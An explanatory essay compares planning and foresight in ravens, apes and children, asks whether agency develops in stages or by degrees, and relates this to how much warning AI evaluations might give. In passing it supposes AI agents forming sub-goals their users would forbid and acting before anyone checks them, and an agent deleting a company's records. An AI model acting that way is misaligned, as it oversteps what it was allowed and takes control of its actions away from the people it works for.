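# Planning and Foresight in Animals and Children, and What They Show about Thresholds of Agency

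## Agency, planning and the question of thresholds

Agency is the capacity to act for goals and to adjust the action when circumstances change. Planning is one use of that capacity, in which an agent chooses present actions for what they will make possible later. Foresight is narrower and means representing a specific future situation and acting now because of it. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers study all three in adult humans, young children and other animals, especially great apes and corvids (the bird family of crows, ravens and jays). They disagree about whether human planning differs from that of other animals in degree or in kind. The question also interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, because they want to know whether AI systems will come to pursue goals gradually or all at once, and living creatures provide the longest record of agency.

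### A thermostat, a raven and a child

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a target temperature, and keeps it on for longer if somebody opens a window. In a thin sense this fits the definition of agency, since the device tends to bring about one state and its output changes with conditions. Many philosophers would still not call it an agent. On the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to act intentionally is to act for a reason. On Davidson's version, an intention consists of a desire for a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that starting from this account makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

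Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, start with simple cases. They think a motion-sensitive light switch, with its fixed responses to a stimulus, has hardly any agency. A sponge larva has somewhat more. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. The thermostat belongs near the bottom of this range, perhaps a little above the light switch, because its effect on the room feeds back into what it does next. It does not learn, and it responds only to the present temperature.

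In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) reported on captive ravens that had learned to get food from a box by dropping a stone through a small tube (KQED). The experimenters took the box away and later offered each bird a tray that held the stone among useless objects. The ravens usually took the stone, and in one version they kept it overnight, for 17 hours, until the box came back.

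Unlike the thermostat, this bird has learned what the stone does, and it picks the stone when there is no box in sight, so nothing in its surroundings makes the stone useful at that moment. The choice must depend on something the bird retains from before. That could be a representation of the box it will meet tomorrow, which would be foresight. It could also be a value that the stone acquired in training, when food followed its use. This would be associative learning, in which stimuli and actions gain or lose value according to what has followed them. Much of the research on animal planning is aimed at distinguishing foresight from associative learning.

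Keeping the stone also takes some control. In another version of the experiment, the tray also held a piece of food, which the bird had to pass up to take the tool. Psychologists class this kind of control as executive function, the set of abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, chiefly inhibition, working memory and flexible switching. In Lund University's announcement of the results, Osvath described this kind of planning as several abilities working together, including inhibition and different forms of memory. A person can have foresight but fail to exercise executive function, for example by knowing that it will be cold later and still running out without a coat.

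In a hypothetical case, a six-year-old packs a bag for two nights at her grandparents' house. She puts in pyjamas in the middle of the morning, when she is not tired, and a swimsuit in case the weather stays good. The raven prepared for one event, of a kind it had already met, with one object it had practised using, whereas the child prepares for several needs at once, some of which she does not feel now and some of which may never arise. She may also never have slept at the house before and may know it only from what her parents have told her.

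The three cases should not be read as a ranking that puts children one step above ravens. Kabadayi and Osvath note that jays have passed tests in which they had to provide for future hunger while already full, so acting for an unfelt need may not be unique to humans. They also claim that their ravens did better on first trials than 4-year-old children did in a comparable set-up. That comparison is weak support for any ranking, because it is between separate studies and rests on five birds with earlier training on the objects. It does suggest that "what a child can do" is too loose a standard, since a child of four and a child of six may differ a good deal.

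### The dispute about warning

Planning matters to AI safety because a system that plans needs less instruction, which leaves people with less control over the steps it takes. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the vehicle works out the route, the lane changes and the braking. Nobody would use such a taxi if they had to specify each step. But a system that forms its own sub-goals may form some that its user would have forbidden, and it may act on them before anyone has checked them.

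On a threshold view, dangerous goal pursuit could appear with little warning. A system's other skills would pose little danger until it gained some missing ability, such as holding a distant goal fixed while working through obstacles, so tests of earlier systems would have shown little cause for alarm. On a graded view, weaker forms would come first. Some systems would plan badly, plan only over short spans, or give up the goal when the first step failed, and researchers could study these systems and build safeguards before stronger forms arrived.

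Whether agency grows by degrees or has a threshold affects what evaluators can infer from a reassuring test result. If it grows by degrees, a system that plans only feebly is probably some way from dangerous planning, and evaluators can estimate the distance from how fast the scores are rising. If there is a threshold, they can learn something from the same result about the system they tested, but very little about its successor.

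Chai and Railton's account partly supports each side. They break agency into seven capacities, including planning, and place each on a potentially continuous scale, which suggests that agency comes in degrees. But they also hold that the capacities are connected, and that a system which has them together can act in a coordinated way, such as by pursuing one goal over time and through changing circumstances. If a task needs all seven, gaining the last one could change behaviour a great deal even if each had developed gradually. So it matters whether the supposed threshold is in the mechanism, in success at a task, or in the consequences for the world.

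### Natural minds and machines

Writers who appeal to ravens, apes and children in this dispute need answers to two separate questions. The first is whether agency in animals and children comes in degrees or in stages, where a stage is a period marked by a kind of processing that was absent before. Experiments and observations of development can provide direct evidence on this question. The second is whether the answer also applies to machines.

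Whether children acquire planning in one step does not settle whether AI systems do, or vice versa, because the two acquire their abilities in different ways and in a different order. Even if children did acquire planning in one step, at about the age of four, that step would reflect brains that mature in a certain order, in a body, among adults who talk to them. Large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, can describe a plan fluently before they can carry one out, whereas a raven carries out whatever plan it has without describing it. Chai and Railton stress that the training of these models differs fundamentally from how humans come to language, and that people outside the system still set most of its goals.

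Even if agency evolved gradually in nature, it might not develop gradually in engineered systems. Brains change by small amounts between generations, but engineers can multiply a system's computing power, or join two components that had never worked together, from one version to the next.

Even when comparing two animals, researchers need to be careful about inferring a shared cognitive mechanism from shared behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on the central difficulty, that very different cognitive mechanisms may underlie exactly the same behaviour. The entry recommends caution when researchers apply rich psychological concepts, such as episodic memory, to AI. A machine and a crow might pass the same test through entirely different mechanisms.

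### Two lineages, 320 million years apart

Evolutionary history bears on the dispute. The last common ancestor of corvids and mammals was a lizardlike animal that lived about 320 million years ago, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Other sources give dates from 300 to 324 million years ago. If ravens and apes both plan, either that ancestor could already plan and most of its descendants lost the ability, or planning evolved at least twice.

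Kabadayi and Osvath think it very unlikely that the common ancestor of apes and birds had such skills, partly because of evidence from monkeys, which are much more closely related to apes than birds are. In the two studies they cite, monkeys failed planning tasks of the kind that apes pass. This suggests that the ability arose within the ape lineage, long after the split from birds.

Brain anatomy supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Mammals have a neocortex, a six-layered outer sheet that anatomists long thought was necessary for advanced cognition. Birds have clusters of neurons without those layers. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the circuits in one such cluster, the dorsal ventricular ridge, resemble those of the neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and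 found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates share. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two methods. Fernando García-Moreno's group followed cells in the developing brains of chickens, mice and geckos and found that the mature circuits look much alike, but their neurons form at different times, in a different order and in different places. A group at Heidelberg University found similar circuitry made of distinct cell types. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) summarised the conclusion as convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately in different lineages. Inheritance still played some part. Quanta Magazine reports that birds and mammals share inhibitory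 neurons, which damp the activity of others, and that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that guide the development of these regions.

These studies are about chickens and about circuits in general. The Achucarro institute lists the paper from García-Moreno's group with "sensory circuits" in its title. Nobody has yet traced a planning circuit in a raven back through its evolution. The nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird forebrain, is somewhat more relevant to planning. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* says that it works much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex and is fundamental to executive function. The evidence that planning itself evolved twice still comes mainly from behaviour and the family tree.

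### What two origins say about a rare step

A threshold is most plausible if planning depends on one improbable innovation. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed a related idea in 1983, the "hard steps" model, to explain why intelligent life took so long to appear. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes a hard step as a change that was essential to human origins and whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time available on Earth. Later authors added that a hard step should have happened only once, which would exclude image-forming eyes, since they evolved perhaps 40 times.

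Human intelligence alone cannot show whether such a step exists. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, any civilisation asking the question will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, whether this happens on most planets with life or on hardly any. Ravens are better evidence, because we could have asked the question even if they had never become intelligent.

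Suppose that the chance of planning evolving outside our own lineage were one in a thousand if it needs a very rare step, and one in two if it does not. A raven that plans would then favour the second hypothesis by 500 to 1. These figures are invented, but the ratio is large for any reading of "very rare". If trained habit would produce the same behaviour, however, the ratio falls to about 1, and the behaviour does not help us choose between the hypotheses. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* raises the related doubt that many corvid feats could be adaptations to particular tasks, such as hiding food, rather than products of a general ability. Kabadayi and Osvath chose tool use and barter to meet this objection, since ravens do not habitually do either in the wild.

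Shulman and Bostrom accept the argument from convergence only within limits. The common ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once, and its evolution might have been extraordinarily lucky. Corvid brains may also work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess and be useless for other problems. Since no other species has reached human-level intelligence, a difficult step could still lie between ravens and humans. Convergence is still evidence against a very rare step between the first nervous systems and brains like those of crows and elephants.

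How rarely an ability evolves is also a separate question from how suddenly it appears. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a world in which a smooth path leads to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there, with one in which workable designs are rare and no smooth path exists. That contrast suits their question of how hard AI would be to build, but the mixed cases also matter for the question of warning. Two separate origins of planning, in ravens and in apes, would be compatible with either a single abrupt but easy step in each lineage or many small improvements. Choosing between these explanations requires studying animals that partly succeed at planning tasks and how children go from failing such tasks to passing them.

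## How a degree, a stage and a threshold differ

Two animals differ in degree if both plan by the same kind of processing but one plans further ahead, for more needs, or with fewer mistakes. They differ in kind if one uses processing that the other lacks. A child enters a new stage when it begins to use a kind of processing it lacked before. The idea of stages owes most to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who held that children's thinking passes through a fixed series of them. *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* gives a clear example from the life cycle of a butterfly, in which caterpillar, cocoon and butterfly are stages that each differ sharply from the stages next to them.

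Piaget's own stages are less clear-cut, because he also described periods in which a child prepares for a new stage and then consolidates it. Critics object that this makes development continuous. One reply is that change can be continuous while the structures of thought before and after it differ in kind. If that is right, slow change is not evidence against a stage, and researchers need other evidence to identify one.

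### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold in mechanism is a point at which a new kind of processing appears. A threshold in performance is a point at which success on a task rises steeply. A threshold in consequences is a point past which a small gain in ability has a very large effect on the world. Each can occur without the other two.

Children can acquire a new mechanism for remembering without remembering more. A child who has to remember a list of words can group them by category, recalling all the animals and then all the fruit. This strategy, called clustering, usually helps. But Frick et al. (2022) describe a "utilization deficiency", in which children use the strategy without being told to and recall no more than before. The usual explanation is that clustering takes so much effort at first that too little is left for remembering the words. Something similar may happen in other kinds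 of learning. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 learning curves from four cognitive tasks, with 500 measurements on each curve. A curve made of several pieces fitted better than a single smooth one. Where two pieces met, performance typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, as one would expect if people were changing strategy. Whether a new strategy is a new kind of processing or a new arrangement of old ones depends partly on how finely one sorts processes, but either way a test score taken at the time of the change would not reveal it.

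Early vocabulary shows the reverse, a steep rise in performance that needs no new mechanism. Children begin to pick up words much faster in their second year, and many researchers have proposed that a specialised learning process switches on. McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, simulated a learner that works on all its words in parallel. The time each word takes to learn follows a bell curve, so few words are very easy and many are moderately difficult. The simulated learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 time steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. Its rate rose nearly twelvefold, from about 0.6 words per step to 6.6, only because it had reached the many words of moderate difficulty. Real children may still gain a special mechanism in their second year, but the acceleration is not evidence that they do.

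An invented example shows a threshold in consequences. A population of 1,000 birds lives through the winter on hidden food, and each adult leaves on average 0.99 offspring that survive to breed. After 200 generations, about 134 birds remain. If the birds become very slightly better at finding their stores by the same method, and the average rises to 1.01, there are about 7,300 birds after 200 generations. Their memory and their success in finding food have changed only slightly, but the population now grows instead of shrinking. A stock of techniques handed down from parents to children can behave in the same way, since it grows only if people add to it faster than they lose it.

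So a person can believe that an ability develops gradually and still expect it to have an abrupt effect. In the dispute about warning, that person would expect evaluators to anticipate the ability but might doubt that they would foresee how much the next small gain would matter.

### A task with eight steps

Performance often rises steeply in tasks with several parts. If a task needs *n* independent steps and an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the agent completes the whole task with probability *p* to the power *n*. The second column of the table gives this probability for eight steps.

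| Success on each step | Success on all eight steps | Success on all eight, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 72% |
| 90% | 43% | 92% |
| 95% | 66% | 98% |
| 99% | 92% | 99.9% |

When an agent's skill is low, improving at each step hardly changes its success on the whole task. Going from 50% to 70% on each step raises its success on the task only from 0.4% to 6%, while going from 70% to 95% raises it from 6% to 66%. Someone who tested the agent at those three skill levels, and counted only completed tasks, would see the ability appear suddenly at the third. Success on the task actually rises smoothly, but it seems to jump because the success rates for the steps multiply and the tests are far apart.

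As the number of steps in a task increases, the steep part of the curve moves closer to 100% reliability per step. An agent that is 90% reliable per step completes a 30-step task only 4% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 74% of the time. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, from about 34 to 69. This may be part of the reason that an AI system's time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.

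The formula depends on the steps being independent. A tired child may fumble several steps in one attempt and none in the next. When errors cluster like this, the child completes the task more often than the formula predicts. If all the steps succeed or fail together, the child completes the whole task as often as any single step, and the steep rise disappears.

The third column shows the results if the agent can notice a failed step and try it once more. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², so an agent at 80% per step completes 72% of tasks instead of 17%, without becoming any better at a single step. Checking one's own work and trying again might well count as a new mechanism. Ordinary practice that brought each step from 80% to 96% would produce the same rise, but researchers can tell the two apart by scoring each step on the first attempt.

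### What a group average hides

Averaging over children can have the opposite effect and make sudden changes look smooth. Suppose every child switches abruptly from failing a task to passing it, and the ages at which they switch are normally distributed with a mean of 42 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. The group's pass rate then rises smoothly with age, from about 16% at 36 months to 50% at 42 months and 84% at 48 months.

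A gradual model can give the same averages. Suppose instead that all children of one age are alike, and that each child's chance of passing a trial is 16% at 36 months, 50% at 42 and 84% at 48. If a researcher gives each child only one trial, the results at one age cannot distinguish the two models. At 42 months, for example, half of the children pass under both.

Giving each child twelve trials separates the abrupt model from the gradual one. Tasks such as the forked tube are short enough to repeat this many times. In that task, an object may fall from either of two exits, and the child must cover both to be sure of catching it. Under the abrupt model, children aged 42 months score either 0 or 12. Under the gradual model, their scores spread around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.7, which is the square root of 12 × 0.5 × 0.5. About 85% of them score between 4 and 8, and only one in 2,048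 scores 0 or 12. Allowing for slips does not change this much. If children who have switched pass 90% of trials and the others pass 10%, scores cluster near 11 and near 1, and almost no children score in the middle.

The gradual model is harder to rule out when children of the same age differ widely, with some near the bottom of the range and some near the top. The best evidence therefore comes from testing the same individuals repeatedly.

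Researchers studying animal learning met this problem first. *Slow or sudden* traces it to the 1930s, when the psychologist I. Krechevsky argued that only the study of individual animals could yield valid information about behaviour. Curves averaged across rats show smooth, gradual learning. According to Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind*, this smoothness is an artefact of averaging, because the conditioned response starts suddenly in each animal, but at different times. Harris partly disagrees. He fitted curves to individual rats' trial-by-trial responses and found that responding often began late but then rose relatively gradually. A model in which learning grows smoothly, but shows in behaviour only once it passes a certain strength, fitted his rats equally well, so even a sudden start in one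 animal's behaviour may have a gradual cause.

### Signs of a true transition

Since neither a steep curve nor a smooth one settles the matter, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, looked for a set of signs that should occur together. They took them from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about smooth changes in causes that produce sudden changes in behaviour. Their main model, the cusp, has one behaviour *Z* and two causes, *X* and *Y*. The behaviour settles where

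*Z*³ − *YZ* − *X* = 0.

One can picture *Z* as the position of a ball in a landscape. If *Y* is 0, the landscape has a single valley, which shifts continuously as *X* changes. If *Y* is 3, there are two valleys with a hill between them whenever *X* lies between −2 and 2. If *X* starts far below −2 and rises slowly, the ball stays in the lower valley, moving gradually up to *Z* = −1, until *X* reaches 2. The lower valley then disappears and the ball rolls across to *Z* = 2. When *X* falls again, the ball stays in the upper valley after *X* passes 2 and leaves it only when *X* reaches −2.

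This example shows several of the signs. A small change in the cause makes a large, sudden change in the behaviour. Scores have two peaks with a gap between them, because nobody stays on the hill. The jump also happens at a different point depending on the direction of change, which mathematicians call hysteresis. Van der Maas and Molenaar illustrate hysteresis with the mathematician Christopher Zeeman's model of aggression in dogs. A frightened dog attacks only when it has become very angry, but once attacking, it carries on after much of the anger has gone.

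The remaining signs concern instability. Two individuals who start out almost alike may end up in different valleys. Near a transition, a small disturbance has a large effect, the system takes longer to settle afterwards, and scores become unusually variable. If the transition is real, all the signs should appear, except that hysteresis may be absent. A system that always settles in the deeper of the two valleys switches at the same point in both directions, and so shows no hysteresis.

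The best data van der Maas and Molenaar had were on conservation, the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes, as when somebody rolls a ball of clay into a sausage. In 1970 the psychologist Peter Bentler published the conservation scores of 560 children aged 4 to 8. Most scores lay near the bottom or the top. Bentler took this as evidence against Piaget, since he expected a third peak for children in transition. Under the cusp model there should be no third peak, because a child in transition has no stable way of thinking, and her scores fall in one group or the other.

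Two peaks are still weak evidence by themselves. Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that few children will score in the middle if growth is continuous but speeds up for a while, or if children tend to pass or fail the test's items together. Hysteresis would be stronger evidence, but researchers can't test for it using age, because they can't make a child younger to see at what age she loses the ability. They would have to find the real cause, perhaps the capacity of short-term memory, and raise and lower it. In 1980, P. F. W. Preece proposed something close to a workable test. A child who has not grasped conservation may say that a clay sausage weighs more because it is longer and then, as it gets thinner, that it weighs less. Preece expected the child to change back at a different thickness when the experimenter made the sausage fatter again. This would show hysteresis between two wrong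 answers within one of Piaget's stages, but not between stages.

Preece's example also shows a limit of the whole method. The signs can show that behaviour jumps while its causes change smoothly, but not that the processing after the jump was absent before it. Zeeman's dog, for example, could both flee and attack before the jump. To establish a stage, researchers also need evidence of how the child or animal solves the task.

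### Overlapping waves

The psychologist Robert Siegler collected evidence of that sort using the microgenetic method, repeatedly observing a child's attempts at a problem while she learned to solve it. He recorded how she solved it as well as whether she was right. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports his conclusion that the staircase of stages vanishes "like a statistical mirage" on closer inspection. He replaced it with a model of overlapping waves. According to Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*, children use several strategies at any one age, rely more on the advanced ones as they grow, and also discover new ones.

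A child adding 3 and 5 may count from one to eight on her fingers one day, start from five and count on three the next, and go back to counting from one the day after. She has learned the better method but still sometimes uses the old one. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) fitted a statistical model of growth to the strategies children chose in multiplication, and confirmed that children take up and drop strategies gradually.

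Siegler's account allows for a threshold in mechanism, because a child does something new the first time she counts on from five. But on this account the new strategy does not take over at once. Her scores rise only as fast as her use of it spreads, so there need not be a threshold in performance.

| Data | True transition | Overlapping waves |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of many children on repeated trials | Two peaks, few scores in the middle | Many scores in the middle while strategies compete |
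| One child over several months | Steady failure, a short unstable period, steady success | Long periods of mixed results, with relapses |
| Strategies within one session | Mostly one, except near the switch | Several, old and new together |
| Raising and then lowering the cause | The switch may come at different points | No particular reason for a difference |

The two accounts agree on more than the table suggests. Both predict that children will waver, so a child who passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday doesn't favor either account, and how long the wavering lasts is better evidence. Both also imply that children who waver should gain most from teaching. Van der Maas and Molenaar expect training to help only children close to a transition. Science News reports Siegler's finding that children who produce several strategies, even wrong ones, often learn more than those who produce one or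 two.

Baker and colleagues made a direct comparison, though they tested children's understanding of other minds rather than planning. In the false-belief task, a child hears, for example, that Sally put a marble in a basket and that Anne moved it while Sally was away, and has to say where Sally will look. Most three-year-olds point to where the marble really is, and most five-year-olds answer correctly. Baker and colleagues gave versions of this task repeatedly to 52 children in New Jersey and Bristol. For each child, they compared the hypothesis that the chance of passing had changed at some point with the hypothesis that it had stayed the same.

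Nine children passed their first three trials and had little room to improve. Nine of the other 43 showed substantial evidence of a change. Only three of these, or perhaps five, clearly went from almost constant failure to almost constant success. Others moved from one middling pass rate to another, such as from 12% to 50%, or from a middling rate to the top, such as from 40% to 100%. Four children failed consistently. At least ten showed what Baker and colleagues call "stably unstable" performance, passing between 10% and 90% of trials over several months with no sign of a lasting change.

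These results fit overlapping waves better than a single switch that all children go through, but they are not decisive. The evidence was weak in either direction for about two-thirds of the 43 children, because roughly 20 trials are too few to show that a child's chance of passing has stayed constant. The researchers also recorded only right and wrong answers, so they could not tell whether a child with unstable results was alternating between two ways of thinking, as Siegler would expect, or guessing. The clearest result is that a child's average reveals little about how the child's performance changed over time. Two children each passed about half of their trials, but one failed nearly all of the early trials and passed nearly all of the later ones, while the other kept passing some and failing others to the end.

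## Agency as a ladder of kinds or a profile of dimensions

Some theories of agency describe a ladder. Each rung adds a new kind of control, and an animal on a high rung keeps all the kinds below it, which implies thresholds in mechanism. Other theories describe a profile, in which a being can score high on one dimension of agency and low on another. Two beings can then differ a great deal without either being the more advanced agent.

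### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello distinguishes goal-directed agents, which he traces to ancient vertebrates; intentional agents, to ancient mammals; rational agents, to ancient great apes; and socially normative agents, to humans. All four are feedback control systems that pursue a goal, decide how to reach it and monitor whether the action is working, but they differ in what supervises this feedback loop.

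Lizards serve as living models of the goal-directed agent. According to emptywheel's *Intentional Agency*, a blog post on the book, a lizard that notices a change stops what it is doing and then responds to the new situation, so it makes one go-or-stop decision after another. A squirrel can consider several options at once and choose between them. It does this with an executive tier, which supervises perception and action and can hold back a strong impulse that does not suit the situation.

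Great apes have a further tier that supervises the executive one. Tomasello calls it reflective or metacognitive, meaning that it monitors the ape's own thinking. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews his main evidence, which comes from experiments with food hidden in opaque tubes. Apes chose a tube at once if they had watched an experimenter hide the food, but often bent down and looked inside first if they had not. Later experiments make it unlikely that they were simply following a rule of searching whenever no food was in view. The apes did not look if they had heard the food rattle in a tube or had already found the other tube empty. They looked more often when the food was better or when more time had passed since they saw it.

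Human partners also regulate each other. When two three-year-olds agree to do something together and one wanders off, the other protests, often by appealing to what "we" do or what one has to do. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* describes this as a feedback loop between the two children.

In *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello (2024) finds comparable steps in childhood. From birth, infants represent what is actually the case. At 9 to 12 months they begin to represent possibilities, and at 3 to 4 years they begin to represent what must be so or what one ought to do.

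| Kind of agent | What it adds | Lineage | Age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A feedback loop between goal, action and result | Ancient vertebrates | Birth |
| Intentional | An executive tier that compares options and inhibits impulses | Ancient mammals | 9–12 months |
| Rational | A reflective tier that monitors the executive tier | Ancient great apes | 3–4 years |
| Socially normative | Regulation by partners and by shared standards | Humans | Joint agency at 9–12 months, collective agency at 3–4 years |

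The last column does not follow the order of the rows. Shared agency evolved after reflection, but children start to act jointly with others at least two years before they become reflective agents. This does not necessarily count against Tomasello's account, since evolution can change when an ability appears in a child's life, but it means that children do not develop these kinds of agency in the order they evolved.

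Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, calls the evolved architectures "qualitatively distinct", so he clearly means differences of kind. The evidence for a difference of kind between apes and other mammals is less clear. Monkeys can learn to decline a difficult problem and take a small, certain reward instead, which suggests that they register their own uncertainty, though they typically need hundreds of trials to learn this. Tomasello writes that primates, "and perhaps especially great apes", may have special metacognitive skills. His best argument for a difference of kind is that the non-primate mammals tested so far do not seem to seek out information they lack.

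### Other places to draw a line

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different ladder, based on where a creature tries out its options. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and natural selection removes those with bad ones. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try actions in an inner model, so they can reject dangerous ones without taking them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that other people made, such as words and numbers.

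In Dennett's terms, the dispute about the raven and its stone is over whether the bird is Skinnerian or Popperian. Dennett counted fish and even many invertebrates as Popperian, whereas Tomasello puts lizards at the bottom of his ladder. Both ladders can be useful, but an animal's rank depends on which feature the theorist chose to sort by.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) and later work, the philosopher Michael Bratman draws a single line between agents that act for a purpose and planning agents. A cat stalking a bird acts for a purpose, because it wants the bird and does what seems likely to catch it. A planning agent also forms intentions that settle later choices. If a woman decides on Monday to take Thursday's train to see her brother, she does not reconsider the visit each morning. Her decision gives her new problems to solve, such as how to reach the station, and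 rules out conflicting options, such as a dentist's appointment on Thursday.

In a loose sense, planning means choosing present actions by what they will make possible later. A stricter sense also requires settling on a future action and keeping to it even if something slightly better comes along. A raven that keeps a stone to open a box tomorrow may plan in the loose sense, but a single choice between objects does not show that it plans in the stricter one.

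Bratman has a good argument that his line marks a difference of kind. A person can want two things that clash, but cannot rationally intend both, so an intention is not just a strong desire. An agent that acquires intentions therefore acquires a new kind of mental state. But intentions can be more or less firm. Designers of belief-desire-intention architectures, which are programs built on Bratman's model, can set how often a program reconsiders its intentions. If it reconsiders after every step, its intentions make little difference to what it does. An agent can therefore cross a threshold in mechanism without a matching jump in behaviour.

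Persistence alone is also poor evidence of an intention, because an agent without intentions would stick to its course if switching took a lot of time or effort. Better signs would be that the agent stops considering options that conflict with its plan and starts working out how to carry out the plan.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a line much lower down. They sort systems by how they turn an input *I* into an output *R*. A Class I system has no memory:

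*R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*),

where *α* is a gain that does not depend on the input and *ε* is noise. An ordinary electrical resistor belongs here. A Class II system can remember past inputs, but it transforms them by a fixed rule *T*. Their example is a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the voltages that it received earlier. In a Class III system, the output also changes the rule:

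*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Kagan and colleagues simulated a memristor that adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity. When they drove an ordinary memristor with a repeating wave, a graph of its output against its input traced the same loop each time, but the self-adjusting memristor's loop drifted. They claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

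The proposal, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, has a weakness in the line between Class II and Class III. The update rule *G* is fixed, so if *T* counts as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows a fixed rule with a larger memory and falls into Class II. A language model raises this problem because its trained parameters usually stay the same while it runs, but each word it produces joins the text from which it produces the next. Thermostats are also a problem, because Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" ones in Class I and "bang-bang" ones in Class II, although engineers commonly use both names for the same device. Even a sharp line between Class II and Class III would not separate ravens from children, because both learn and so lie well above it.

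### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the search for a line and describes agency along five dimensions.

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, a being keeps seeking certain states and restores them after a disturbance, as bacteria do. At a high level, it represents outcomes and their values separately from its actions, and works out which action is best.
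- **Autonomy.** The being starts its own activity. It scores higher if its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what evolution or a designer built in.
- **Efficacy.** The being affects the world without somebody else acting for it.
- **Planning.** The being makes decisions that depend on one another over time. A minimum is having learned that something can be worth getting for what it leads to.
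- **Intentionality.** The being acts for reasons. Dung takes it to be enough for this that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung argues that a being with no goals is not an agent, so the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness. Apart from that, he thinks a being could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has very little efficacy but may plan and reflect as well as anyone.

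On a ladder, any two agents can be compared, because either they share a rung or one stands higher. Dung, by contrast, would say that one being has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each dimension had three levels and beings received their levels at random, only about a quarter of pairs would pass this test. In real animals the scores probably tend to rise together, so more pairs would pass.

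The two approaches differ less when the subjects are all animals. Dung accepts that every animal has at least minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, which makes these dimensions less useful for comparing animals. The remaining dimensions, planning and intentionality, both depend on intelligence. Chai and Railton also describe agency as a space of many dimensions, but add that agents may form clusters within it, and that these might correspond to different types of agent. Tomasello's rungs could be such clusters. Showing that they are would require finding that few animals fall between them.

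### A raven, a three-year-old and an AI agent

The table compares three profiles. "AI agent" here means a language model with tools for running programs, editing files and sending messages. The unmarked scores follow from Dung's general remarks about animals and mammals, and the marked scores are judgements.

| Dimension | Raven | Three-year-old | Current AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Medium (judgement) | High (judgement) | Medium (judgement) |
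| Autonomy | High (judgement) | High | Low to medium (judgement) |
| Efficacy | High | High | Medium (judgement) |
| Planning | Medium (judgement) | Low to medium (judgement) | High on digital tasks (judgement) |
| Intentionality | Low or unknown (judgement) | Medium (judgement) | Disputed (judgement) |

The raven's planning score is based partly on a related species, the scrub jay, which Dung names as an example of at least minimal planning. If trained habit turned out to explain the stone experiments, the raven's scores for planning and goal-directedness would both fall. The child's efficacy score is also open to doubt, because Dung reserves the top level for beings that act without assistance or monitoring, and adults rarely leave a three-year-old unmonitored for long.

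The AI agent is the hardest to score. Dung's claim that language models lack autonomy and efficacy applies to models that only produce text. An agent with tools can work for hours after one instruction, though it usually needs that instruction to begin. Dung also gives low efficacy to a program that acts only in a virtual world, such as a video game character, but an agent that deletes a company's records affects the real world. On intentionality, the agent can state its reasons and criticise them, which a raven cannot, but people disagree about whether those stated reasons drive its behaviour.

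If these scores are roughly right, neither the raven nor the AI agent has more agency than the other, because the agent plans further ahead but the raven depends less on others. The child scores at least as high as the raven on everything except perhaps planning, so whether the two can be ranked depends on that uncertain comparison.

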